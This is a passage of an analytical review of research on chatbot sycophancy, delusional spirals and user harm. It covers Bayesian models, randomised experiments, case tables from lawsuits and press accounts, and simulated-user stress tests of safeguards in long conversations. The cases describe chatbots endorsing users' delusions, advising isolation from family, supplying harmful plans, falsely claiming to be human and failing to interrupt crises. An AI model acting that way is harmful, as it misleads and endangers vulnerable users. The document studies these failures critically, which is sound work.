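The model leaves out outside evidence, and one strong piece of it can outweigh many weak replies. Suppose a user's confidence has just passed 99%, and an expert gives a verdict that is 100 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, her confidence drops to about 56%. Gemini's verdict may have had a similar effect on Brooks. Leaving out such evidence is more realistic for a user who has withdrawn from other people, as ChatGPT advised Torres to do. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) extends the approach to a social network and examines whether a few well-connected people who know about the problem could stop false beliefs from spreading.

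The simulated user also treats every reply as new, independent evidence. Fifty independent confirmations would multiply her odds by more than 600 million. But the answers to Brooks's many reality checks all came from one program, so together they deserved little more weight than one answer. A user who understood this would become confident much more slowly. The simulated user is ideal only in that she reasons correctly from her assumption about the chatbot, which is wrong in the basic version.

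Batista and Griffiths tested a related prediction on 557 people. They show mathematically that examples chosen to fit a person's guess make her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them. GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A participant who guessed that the numbers rise by two might then see 8, 10 and 12, which fits both the guess and the rule.

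| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the version told to confirm guesses. Most participants remained wrong and became slightly more confident, even though the sequences they saw fitted the rule. This supports the idea that true information can mislead when it is selective. But a rise of 5.4 points is far from certainty, and the task was a five-minute puzzle with no personal importance. The groups also differed in completion, with about 16% of those who saw random sequences giving no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose guesses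 the chatbot confirmed.

### When the user and the chatbot both change

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user's belief changes but the sycophancy rate stays fixed. In a real chat, the user's growing enthusiasm also affects the chatbot's replies, and memory can carry it into later conversations. In a model by Gallacher, summarised in *Teacher Knows It Best*, the chatbot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction. The two reinforce each other, which speeds up the spiral, and sycophancy can emerge from the exchange itself. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's liking for flattery. In that model, belief tends to settle into one of two stable states, one of them delusional, but it can switch between them.

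These mathematical accounts describe what would follow from certain rules, so they cannot establish how strong the loop is in real chats. The popular comparison with *folie à deux* is even weaker. Nielsen and Osler point out that in *folie à deux*, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them who is not psychotic. A chatbot is not psychotic, and in several of the reported cases the user raised the idea first.

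### A changed sense of reality

Nielsen and Osler also object that accounts of this kind focus too much on beliefs. In their view, psychosis changes a person's whole sense of what is real. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience. People ordinarily take for granted that they share a world with others, and other people help maintain that sense by correcting, adding to and sometimes resisting a person's point of view. A chatbot has no point of view of its own, but it can seem like someone who sees the world as the user does. If it keeps affirming her, she may gradually lose touch with the shared world and settle into a private one.

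They call this *existential drift*. It differs from *epistemic drift*, a term that Morrin and colleagues use for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality and accepted knowledge. A user might feel existential drift as a growing conflict between the chatbot's world and everyone else's. Or she might notice nothing, because the chatbot's companionship hides the isolation that would normally make her notice. Cults and conspiracy groups can have a similar effect, but their members at least have a real community.

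The objection identifies a real gap in the model by Chandra and colleagues, which can explain high confidence in a false belief but not why the belief resists correction. The user in the model always responds to evidence. If she has just reached 99.2% confidence, 12 more contrary replies than supporting ones will bring her back to 50%. A delusion, by definition, persists despite contrary evidence. The meaning of the evidence in the model is also fixed, so a headline that suggests safety always counts in favour of safety. Someone with a delusion may instead treat contrary evidence as support for it.

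Chandra and colleagues could reply that they set out to study only how sycophancy affects belief, and that they hope others will extend the model to effects such as social withdrawal. They could also let the user revise her trust in other people, as the forewarned user does with the chatbot. If she came to think that her sister belonged to the conspiracy, her sister's denials would no longer count against it. Belief alone would then explain some of the resistance to correction, but the model would still leave out how the world feels to her.

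Existential drift is harder to test. Nielsen and Osler call their account of how it might develop speculative, and they think psychosis probably also requires some predisposition. The known cases partly fit both views. Brooks gave up his theory after Gemini rejected it, much as someone misled by bad evidence would. Torres caught ChatGPT flattering him but then came to believe it was sentient. His sense of what was real may have changed, but ChatGPT had also given him a new story to believe and kept agreeing with him.

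## How does a chatbot's reply lead a person to act?

Many people hold false beliefs without ever acting on them dangerously. A chatbot can help turn a belief or a wish into an act in five ways: by endorsing the premise, proposing a task or test, discrediting other people's advice, supplying a plan, or failing to interrupt. Experiments show that a short conversation with a chatbot can change what ordinary people intend and do, but the acts studied are mostly small, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus.

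### Five contributions to an act

Suppose a man suspects that his sister is stealing from their mother. A chatbot *endorses the premise* if it replies that the missing money proves the theft. It *proposes a task or test* if it suggests that he leave cash on a table and watch what his sister does. It *discredits other people's advice* if it tells him that his wife is too naive to see the truth. It *supplies a plan* if it writes an accusing letter and tells him when to send it. It *fails to interrupt* if it keeps discussing the theft after he writes that he is driving to his sister's home to punish her.

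A chatbot can lead a person to act just by endorsing a false belief, because some acts are sensible if the belief is true. ChatGPT saved Allan Brooks effort by drafting his warnings to the authorities, but he sent them because he believed in his supposed discovery.

When a chatbot suggests a way to test a belief, the user has to act as if the belief might be true to carry out the test, even though testing it can look like caution. He may then bring an ambiguous result back to the chatbot. ChatGPT proposed a way for Stein-Erik Soelberg to find out whether his mother was spying on him, but an innocent reaction from her could easily have looked like guilt.

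A friend who hears about a user's plan can object to it. A chatbot removes this obstacle when it discredits the friend's advice. Telling the user to see less of his friends has a similar effect, because then they may never hear about the plan.

A chatbot that fails to interrupt a user contributes to the act only if a different reply would have changed what the user did. Jaswant Singh Chail's case suggests that a reply can change what a user does, because the judge accepted that he gave himself up because his Replika character had told him that his purpose was to live. This is the only link a court has accepted between a particular reply and a particular act in the six cases below, and the reply prevented harm. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots encouraged violence more often than they discouraged it, although most of the violent messages probably came from very few users.

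### Who proposed the act?

The table lists examples of the five contributions in six cases. Most of the full conversations are not public, so "None known" means only that the published accounts contain no clear example.

| Case and main evidence | Endorsed the premise | Proposed a task or test | Discredited others | Supplied a plan | Failed to interrupt | Whose idea was the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
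| Chail, Replika (court judgment quoting the messages) | Yes, called his purpose wise | None known | None known | No, but told him he could act early | Partly, since it also told him to live | His |
| Adam Raine, ChatGPT (lawsuit with log extracts) | Yes, agreed that nobody saw him | None known | Yes, advised him not to confide in his mother | Allegedly | Partly, since it gave referrals but kept talking | His |
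| Soelberg, ChatGPT (chats he posted) | Yes, confirmed a plot against him | Yes, a test of his mother | Yes, treated his mother as a plotter | None known | Yes, told him he was sane | Unknown |
| Jonathan Gavalas, Gemini (lawsuit with log extracts) | Allegedly, said it was his sentient wife | Allegedly, a mission near an airport | Unclear | Allegedly | Disputed, since Google cites referrals | Gemini's, allegedly |
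| Eugene Torres, ChatGPT (press account of the chats) | Yes, said the world was built to contain him | Yes, urged him to expose its "confession" | Told him to have little contact with people | Yes, changes to his drugs | Yes, agreed that he could fly | Mixed |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, Meta's "Big sis Billie" (chat log given to Reuters) | Yes, said it was a real woman | Yes, raised the idea of meeting | None known | Yes, gave an address | Yes, accepted his offer to travel | The meeting was the chatbot's, the journey his |

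Chail and Raine each raised the idea of the harmful act themselves, and their chatbots agreed with them at least some of the time. In Wongbandue's case, the chatbot proposed the meeting, and in Gavalas's, it proposed the attack, if the lawsuit is accurate. Torres's case is mixed because he asked how to escape the simulation he believed he was in, and ChatGPT proposed the drug changes and the isolation.

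An act is easier to attribute to a chatbot when it would make no sense without the chatbot's claims, as with Wongbandue's journey. Chail, by contrast, already had his plan when he joined Replika.

Every chatbot in the table endorsed the user's premise, or allegedly did. This is weak evidence of how dangerous endorsement is, since reporters and lawyers took an interest in these cases partly because the chatbot had agreed with the user. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive different replies. Some measure what people say they will do, some what people later report having done, and others what researchers see them do.

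### Stated intentions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how approval affects people's willingness to repair a conflict. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove.

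Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
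| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect on willingness to repair was smallest, at half a point or about 10%, in the live chat, which was the most realistic of the three experiments. People who remember a real quarrel can rely on their own memory as well as the chatbot's opinion. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as AI-generated made a detectable difference to these ratings. Approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which suggests that a chatbot can weaken that person's influence on the user without criticising them.

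The experiments had no neutral condition, so disapproval may have caused part of the gap by making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Writing an apology is closer to acting than rating one's willingness to apologise is, but the recipient was imaginary.

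The same researchers gave 11 language models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deception, self-harm and irresponsible behaviour, and measured how often the models endorsed the acts. On average, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the act. But a typical model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the acts. Replies that avoid judgement may still fail to stop a person from acting.

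Repeated chatbot use could gradually change how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five experiments with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Talking about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot made participants feel good at the time but did not increase their connection to the people in their lives. If conversations with other people start to feel like more work, a user may hear fewer objections from them, even when the chatbot never tells him to avoid anyone.

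### Self-reported actions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial of personal advice from a chatbot (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants, who were representative of the UK population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

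Neither figure measures how many people acted because of the chatbot. Someone who had already decided to exercise more, and then did, could truthfully report following its advice. Others may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The high rate in the control group suggests that people readily follow small suggestions, or at least readily report following them.

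The trial found no clear sign that people were more careful when more was at stake. They reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the participant slightly raised the rate of following advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. A general measure of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed advice, although flattery did in an exploratory analysis.

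Most of the problems were fairly minor, and the researchers did not recruit people who were ill. They also used software to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The trial therefore shows that people say they follow advice that is mostly sensible, but not whether they would follow dangerous advice as readily.

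People seem to reject some bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted a chatbot's moral advice if it came with poor reasons. This tendency may protect users less once they have accepted a false premise. Warning the government is poor advice for a user who has only found a pattern in pi, but it will seem well justified to him if he believes he can break the world's encryption.

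### Observed actions

Researchers can use petitions and donations to see whether people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

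The second experiment compared eight methods of persuasion. Facts about the issue were among the most effective ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A method based on planning when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a combination of all the methods raised it by 23.7. This gives some support to the idea that a plan helps people act on what they already believe, although every method raised signing and the differences were modest.

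The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but they increased signing mainly among those who did. Chail and Raine resemble the second group in one respect, because they already intended to act when the chatbot encouraged them.

The researchers also found that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. But they compared chatbot versions, 15 in one experiment and eight in the other, rather than individual people, so the result does not mean that a person's beliefs have no effect on what he does.

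Another team with some of the same members studied donations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some exchanged messages with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with professional fundraisers, while a control group had a chat unrelated to the charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either.

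A temporary effect can still matter if the person does something irreversible while it lasts. But the researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade people, so the experiments don't show what chatbots tend to do in an ordinary conversation. Nobody is known to have instructed ChatGPT to make Torres change his medication.

### Signs of action in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for effects on users. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when the paper appeared. The team studied *situational disempowerment*, its term for when a person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

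Language models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. When a conversation had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, Opus also looked for signs that the user had been disempowered.

| What the model identified | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
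| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against his own values | 0.018% | 270 |

The figure of 0.048%, or about one conversation in 2,000, includes users who only made remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". It also includes users who appeared to have acted on a false belief, for example by filing documents, moving home, ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Counting only the conversations that the model flagged, the rate of apparent action was therefore lower. The 0.018% figure covers a different problem, such as sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it because "it wasn't me".

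The true rates could be higher. The model analyzed each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who acted later and never mentioned it in that chat. The first stage also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, which probably excluded many people planning an attack. The true rates could also be lower, because Opus could misclassify a joke or fiction as a real event, and nobody checked with the users. Even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate of something this rare. In tests, more than 95% of Opus's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

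The conversations also contain several of the five contributions:

- In some, Claude treated workplace disputes or technical glitches as proof of persecution, and it rarely suggested professional help.
- In others, it called users' partners toxic or abusive and told the users to leave them.
- Some users received complete romantic messages with instructions about when to send them.

Claude may sometimes have been right about a partner, but it had heard only one side.

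Signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is a correlation, and loneliness or illness could explain both. Users gave positive ratings more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their values. This may be because users who regret an act know that something went wrong, while those who still believe a false story may be grateful for it.

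Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that year, especially from about June 2025. The rise could reflect changes in Claude, in its users or in what they were willing to tell it.

### From small acts to extreme ones

Experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot can change a person's intentions in an everyday conflict and cause a small, immediate act. The evidence that people follow its advice on serious personal matters is weaker because it relies on self-reports. The Claude conversations suggest that some users act on false beliefs that a chatbot has endorsed, but they do not show what those users would have done without the endorsement. The claim that repeated agreement can lead someone to kill themselves or another person is conjecture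 based on individual cases.

The conjecture is worth taking seriously because Torres and Brooks talked to ChatGPT for far longer than the participants in these trials, and some of the people in the cases were isolated or ill. If chatbots mainly influence people who are already inclined to act, the average effect in a general population could be small even though the effect on a few people is large.

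The comparison between a donation and an extreme act is also doubtful. Giving 20 pence to a children's charity costs little, and most people approve of it. Killing someone requires a person to overcome fear, conscience and usually the objections of others. A delusion might weaken these obstacles by changing what the act means to the person. The Belgian man who used Chai believed that his death would save the planet, and Gavalas allegedly believed that he was freeing his wife. A chatbot's endorsement of such a belief could matter more than its encouragement of the act, but no experiment has tested this.

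Trials of this size would be too small to settle the question even if researchers looked for extreme acts. If none of the 2,302 people in the UK trial had done anything extreme, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 770, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a very large number of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots would do something extreme.

Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal or delusional people to a chatbot that encourages them. Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to a single structured conversation partly for ethical reasons. Researchers can use chat logs to compare what users did after replies that encouraged an act and after replies that discouraged it, but this evidence is weaker because the users who received encouragement may have been more determined from the start.

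## How much depends on the length of the conversation?

Many of the affected users talked to chatbots for hours a day, but the evidence does not show that length itself caused the harm. In tests with simulated users, some models reply worse as a conversation goes on and others reply better. The idea that long chats are dangerous combines three claims:

- **Safeguards weaken as a chat grows.** The same message would get a worse reply late in a conversation than early in it.
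- **Beliefs harden with repetition.** The user becomes surer each time the chatbot agrees, even if its hundredth reply is no worse than its first.
- **People already in trouble talk for longer.** Illness or loneliness comes first, and the long chat is a symptom.

Suppose a man who has hardly slept for three days spends a night telling a chatbot that his employer is poisoning him, and by morning he is certain of it. Any of the three claims could explain this. If the chatbot's safeguards weakened overnight, opening a new chat might have helped. If repetition convinced him, he would have brought his belief into a new chat, which would have helped only if its replies were less agreeable. If he was becoming manic, he needed sleep and a doctor whatever the chatbot wrote. All three could also be true at once, since a man who cannot sleep has more time to write, and a longer chat may bring worse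 replies.

### How long the affected people talked

The table compares eight cases by total exposure and by the length of the last conversation. "Not public" means the published accounts give no figure.

| Person and chatbot | Total exposure | Last conversation | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, Chai | Six weeks | Not public | Press account |
| Sewell Setzer, Character.AI | About ten months | Not public | Lawsuit |
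| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | About seven months, allegedly averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025 | Not public | Lawsuit |
| Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT | More than a year | About four hours | Lawsuit and press account of the log |
| Jaswant Singh Chail, Replika | More than 5,000 messages in about three weeks | Not public | Press account of court evidence |
| Eugene Torres, ChatGPT | Up to 16 hours a day | Not public | Press account |
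| Allan Brooks, ChatGPT | About 300 hours in three weeks | Very long, but no exact figure | Chat log given to reporters |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, Meta's "Big sis Billie" | About 1,000 words | At most the same 1,000 words | Chat log given to reporters |

Total exposure is much better documented than conversation length, so the cases cannot show which matters more. Harm does not require a long conversation, however. Wongbandue set out on his journey after an exchange about a thousandth as long as Brooks's, although his episodes of confusion may have made him easier to persuade.

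The table probably also exaggerates how typical heavy use is, because reporters are more likely to pursue a story with a striking detail such as sixteen hours of use a day.

### Many short chats and a few enormous ones

Moore and colleagues collected logs of 4,761 conversations from 19 users. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, but more than 90% of the 391,562 messages were in the longer half of the conversations. Even if every conversation in the shorter half had the full 14 messages, that half would hold only about 33,000 messages.

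Fourteen of the users supplied more than one conversation, and each of these users had at least one with more than 560 messages. The longest had 5,067. The five users who supplied a single conversation may have chosen the one that went wrong.

In 12 of the 14 larger logs, the longest conversation came in the first half of the user's history, so these users' chats did not keep getting longer. Total exposure was also high. The 11 dated logs cover 346 to 1,006 days, although some of that was probably ordinary use. Since the same people had both very long chats and months of exposure, these logs are not enough to separate the two effects.

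### What the regression on romantic messages shows

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages come before a long stretch of further conversation. They used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. For each of their 28 codes, they fitted this equation to the messages that the code could apply to:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message matches the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (share of the conversation completed) + error

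The ratio e^β₁ compares how much conversation remains after a message that matches the code with how much remains after one that does not, at the same relative point in the chat. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations, but the paper's description of the size of that effect is unclear.

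The equation cannot establish that the romantic message came first and the length followed, although the word "remaining" suggests this. If a conversation has *N* messages and a share *f* is complete, *N*(1 − *f*) messages remain. Two messages at the same relative point therefore differ in the number remaining only if their conversations differ in total length.

For example, a chat of 200 messages has 100 left at its halfway point, and a chat of 1,000 has 500. If only the longer chat contains romantic messages, the method gives a figure five times as large for the conversation remaining after romance. The ratio is the same even if the romance started at message 900, because the longer chat then has 100 messages left and the shorter one has 20 at the same relative point.

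So the result means that romantic messages are concentrated in conversations that are more than twice as long overall. Long chats have more room for every kind of message, but that alone would not produce the result, because the regression compares individual messages. Romance must make up a larger share of the messages in long chats than in short ones. There are at least three possible reasons:

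- A declaration of love keeps the user talking.
- Affection develops late, after hundreds of messages about other things.
- Lonely people both write for longer and fall in love more easily.

The equation has no term for the individual user, so a few people who wrote long, romantic chats could account for much of the effect. Moore's team grouped messages by user when calculating the margins of error, but this does not remove differences between users. Very long conversations also have a large influence because each message counts separately. The chat of 5,067 messages has as much weight as about 360 chats of median length.

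A better comparison would take only chats that had reached, say, 100 messages, and check whether those with a romantic message by then went on for longer. Loneliness could still explain a difference, but romance that began later in a chat would no longer be mistaken for a cause of its length. Moore and colleagues say in their abstract that romance and claims of sentience could either promote heavy use or result from it. But in their conclusion they write that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which is a stronger claim than the regression supports.

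### Repetition and earlier trouble

The claim that beliefs harden with repetition is mainly about total exposure. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a user who starts at 50% needs 12 more confirming replies than disconfirming ones to become 99% sure of a false belief. It makes no difference whether she reads them in one evening or over 12 days, as long as she remembers them.

There is little evidence from real people. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, participants became only slightly more confident over three rounds. Chat logs cover many more rounds, but they record what users wrote rather than how confident they were. Repetition can also make a user suspicious, as Torres and Brooks eventually became, and a chatbot that writes a million words has many chances to contradict itself.

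People who are already in trouble probably talk for longer, at least in some cases. Samuel Whittemore's mania could by itself explain his 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, and Stein-Erik Soelberg and Raine had been in trouble for years before they used it. Brooks's case is harder to explain this way because he had no history of mental illness.

If relatives or doctors could say when a user's first symptoms appeared, researchers could help settle the question by comparing that date with the number of messages the user sent each day. Most of the logs in Moore's study are dated, but the researchers had no official diagnoses to compare them with.

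### Do safeguards weaken?

OpenAI supports the first claim, at least for its own product. In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 post, the company said that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in common, short ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, it said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The admission is credible because it was awkward for the company to make. OpenAI did not say how long a conversation has to be before this happens, or how often it does.

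Adam Raine's chats, as his parents' lawsuit presents them, fit this description only roughly. On 10 March 2025, ChatGPT gave him a sensible answer about suicidal thoughts, but later that month it advised him against confiding in his mother. The change happened over weeks and an unknown number of conversations, while his messages became more alarming. ChatGPT still suggested help on his last night.

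Simulated users allow a more direct test of the effect of conversation length. A program playing the user has no illness that makes it write for longer and no beliefs that can grow stronger, so any change during the conversation must come from the chatbot's replies or the script.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They wrote 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made physics, and a language model, Kimi K2, played the user after that. They tried each opening on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through the ordinary ChatGPT interface and through the API, the connection that software developers use. Research assistants copied the messages into and out of the ordinary interface by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as referring the user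 to help, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

In the ordinary interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to help about equally often over the whole conversation, but at different times, which a test that only counted referrals would have missed. GPT-4o's referrals started high, peaked at turn 4 and then declined. GPT-5's started low, increased throughout and peaked near the end. If a user becomes more deluded as a chat continues, GPT-5's timing is much better, because the referrals come when the user most needs them.

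GPT-4o's decline matches OpenAI's description of a chatbot that mentions a hotline early and later stops. However, each line on the researchers' chart comes from only 14 conversations, and the two assistants often disagreed about individual behaviours (their scores correlated at 0.41). The simulated user also responded to what each model wrote, so by turn 15 GPT-4o and GPT-5 were no longer answering the same messages.

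A chatbot that refers a user to help late in a conversation can still show poor judgement. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally in hospital, while continuing to chat. GPT-5 responded positively and did not question the story.

The interface also made a large difference. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, although OpenAI describes the two versions as equivalent. Researchers usually run automated tests through an API, so their results may not match what ordinary users see.

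### Length or pressure?

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how long a chatbot takes to make its first serious mistake. They wrote profiles of 50 imaginary patients and had GPT-5.2 play them in conversations of up to 20 turns with three other models. GPT-5.2 also judged each reply and stopped the conversation at the first serious mistake. These mistakes included promising that the patient would definitely be fine, acting as a therapist, encouraging the patient to rely only on the chatbot, and confirming a harmful belief.

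In one version, the patient followed a script that gradually became more demanding, whatever the chatbot replied. In the other, which the researchers call adaptive probing, GPT-5.2 looked for weaknesses in each reply and chose the next message to exploit them.

| Model | Conversations with a breach, scripted | Average turn of first breach, scripted | Average turn of first breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
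| DeepSeek-Chat | 98.0% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78.0% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

In the scripted conversations, the first breach came at about turn 9 on average. This seems to support the paper's title, which suggests that safeguards wear away over time, but the script also became harder as it went on. A chatbot with steady safeguards would fail more often at turn 12 than at turn 2 if the message at turn 12 was more difficult.

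Longer conversations would contain more breaches even if the messages did not get harder. If every reply had the same 10% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one in 20 turns would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The researchers found almost exactly that rate, and this calculation assumes no weakening of the safeguards. But with a constant 10% chance, the first breach would come at about turn 7 on average in the conversations that had one. In the scripted version it came later, so the risk did rise during the conversation, because of harder messages, weaker safeguards or both.

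Under adaptive probing, the first breach came before turn 7, although the overall rate was again about 88%. The risk was highest near the start, and chatbots that got through the first few turns were less likely to fail in each later one. This may be because some patients were easier to handle than others. Still, the same proportion of conversations failed in half as many turns, which suggests that the kind of pressure a user applies matters more than the number of turns.

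About half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious patient that nothing bad would happen. Such promises may be harmful, but making them is different from reinforcing a delusion. With patients who had delusions or paranoia, adaptive probing shifted the failures entirely towards endorsing harmful beliefs.

### When the chatbot has already accepted the story

The content of the earlier turns may matter more than their number. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations of 16 turns. They based 30 imaginary users on 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion. Each user had two versions with the same level of distress, one with a delusion and one without. In the standard schedule, the user chatted casually for four turns, was mildly distressed for the next four and moderately distressed for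 four more, then also mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others in the last four.

In the last four turns of the paired conversations, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, urged the user to seek help in 37.2% of its replies when there was no delusion, but in only 8.3% when there was one. With the delusion, OLMo continued with the story even though it detected the user's distress. When the researchers asked the open models to rate that distress before replying, the models gave their highest rating in at least 88% of these late turns, with or without a delusion.

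To find out why, Aquilina and colleagues looked at runs of replies that accepted the user's premise. For example, if a user writes that an angel speaks through the chatbot, a reply that asks what the angel wants accepts the premise. Longer runs were associated with fewer suggestions to seek help in conversations with a delusion (correlation −0.44), but slightly more in conversations without one (+0.26). Runs of replies that only validated the user's feelings were associated with fewer suggestions whether or not there was a delusion.

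The researchers call this build-up "narrative debt". In their view, each reply that leaves the delusion unchallenged makes it harder for the model to step outside the story in a crisis. If they are right, a long chat is dangerous only when the chatbot has spent it agreeing with the delusion. That would also explain why Brooks's requests for reality checks failed in a conversation full of ChatGPT's praise. Gemini gave him a better answer, but this doesn't prove that the history mattered, because he had changed both the history and the chatbot.

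Narrative debt is still a hypothesis. A correlation of −0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how often the models suggested help. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between models, because a weak model could accept more premises and suggest help less often without either causing the other. The researchers also varied how quickly the user's distress rose, which had almost no effect on the average result. But every version had 16 turns and a crisis in the last four, so they did not test the effect of length.

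**Models that improved during the chat.** Unlike OLMo, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies and suggested help earlier when the user was deluded. On the standard schedule, Claude Haiku suggested help in 67% of conversations at the first sign of mild distress, and in nearly all of them by turn 8. For a model like this, a longer history of delusional messages may work as a warning because it contains more evidence that something is wrong.

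This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence of decline. The user's distress increased with each phase, so the models may have been responding to more serious messages rather than to a longer history. None of these three studies isolated length by putting the same final message after a short history and a long one. Their conversations were also short. Twenty turns is 40 messages, and the 14 users in Moore's study with more than one conversation each had a chat at least 14 times that long. OpenAI's warning about "long" conversations may apply to conversations longer than any tested in these studies.

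### Crises within a few turns or hours

Some harmful replies come too early in a conversation for its length to be the cause. Big sis Billie's false claim to be a real woman, for example, did not depend on safeguards weakening over hundreds of messages.

Shamblin's last conversation is harder to interpret. According to CNN, ChatGPT gave the crisis-line number late in the four hours. If its safeguards had simply weakened over that time, the number should have appeared near the beginning and the worst replies near the end. But the conversation followed more than a year of increasingly intimate chats, and if ChatGPT could draw on those, it was in effect a continuation of them.

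A person in a crisis may also resemble the patients in the adaptive test more than those in the scripted one. Cheng, Kang and colleagues point out that people often seek help when their emotions are strongest, and that they then repeat a question until they get the answer they want. Such a conversation may last only minutes. All the breaches in that study happened within 20 turns, so a 20-turn limit would not have prevented any of them.

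## How much depends on memory between conversations?

In tests, memory between conversations made several models more likely to take the user's side, sometimes much more likely. But harm can occur without this memory, since some users acted on a chatbot's claims within a single conversation. The main studies measured only the chatbots' replies, so it is unclear whether memory changes what people believe or do.

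### What memory adds to the context window

Memory takes three main forms. Suppose a man has told ChatGPT that he found a hidden code in stock prices.

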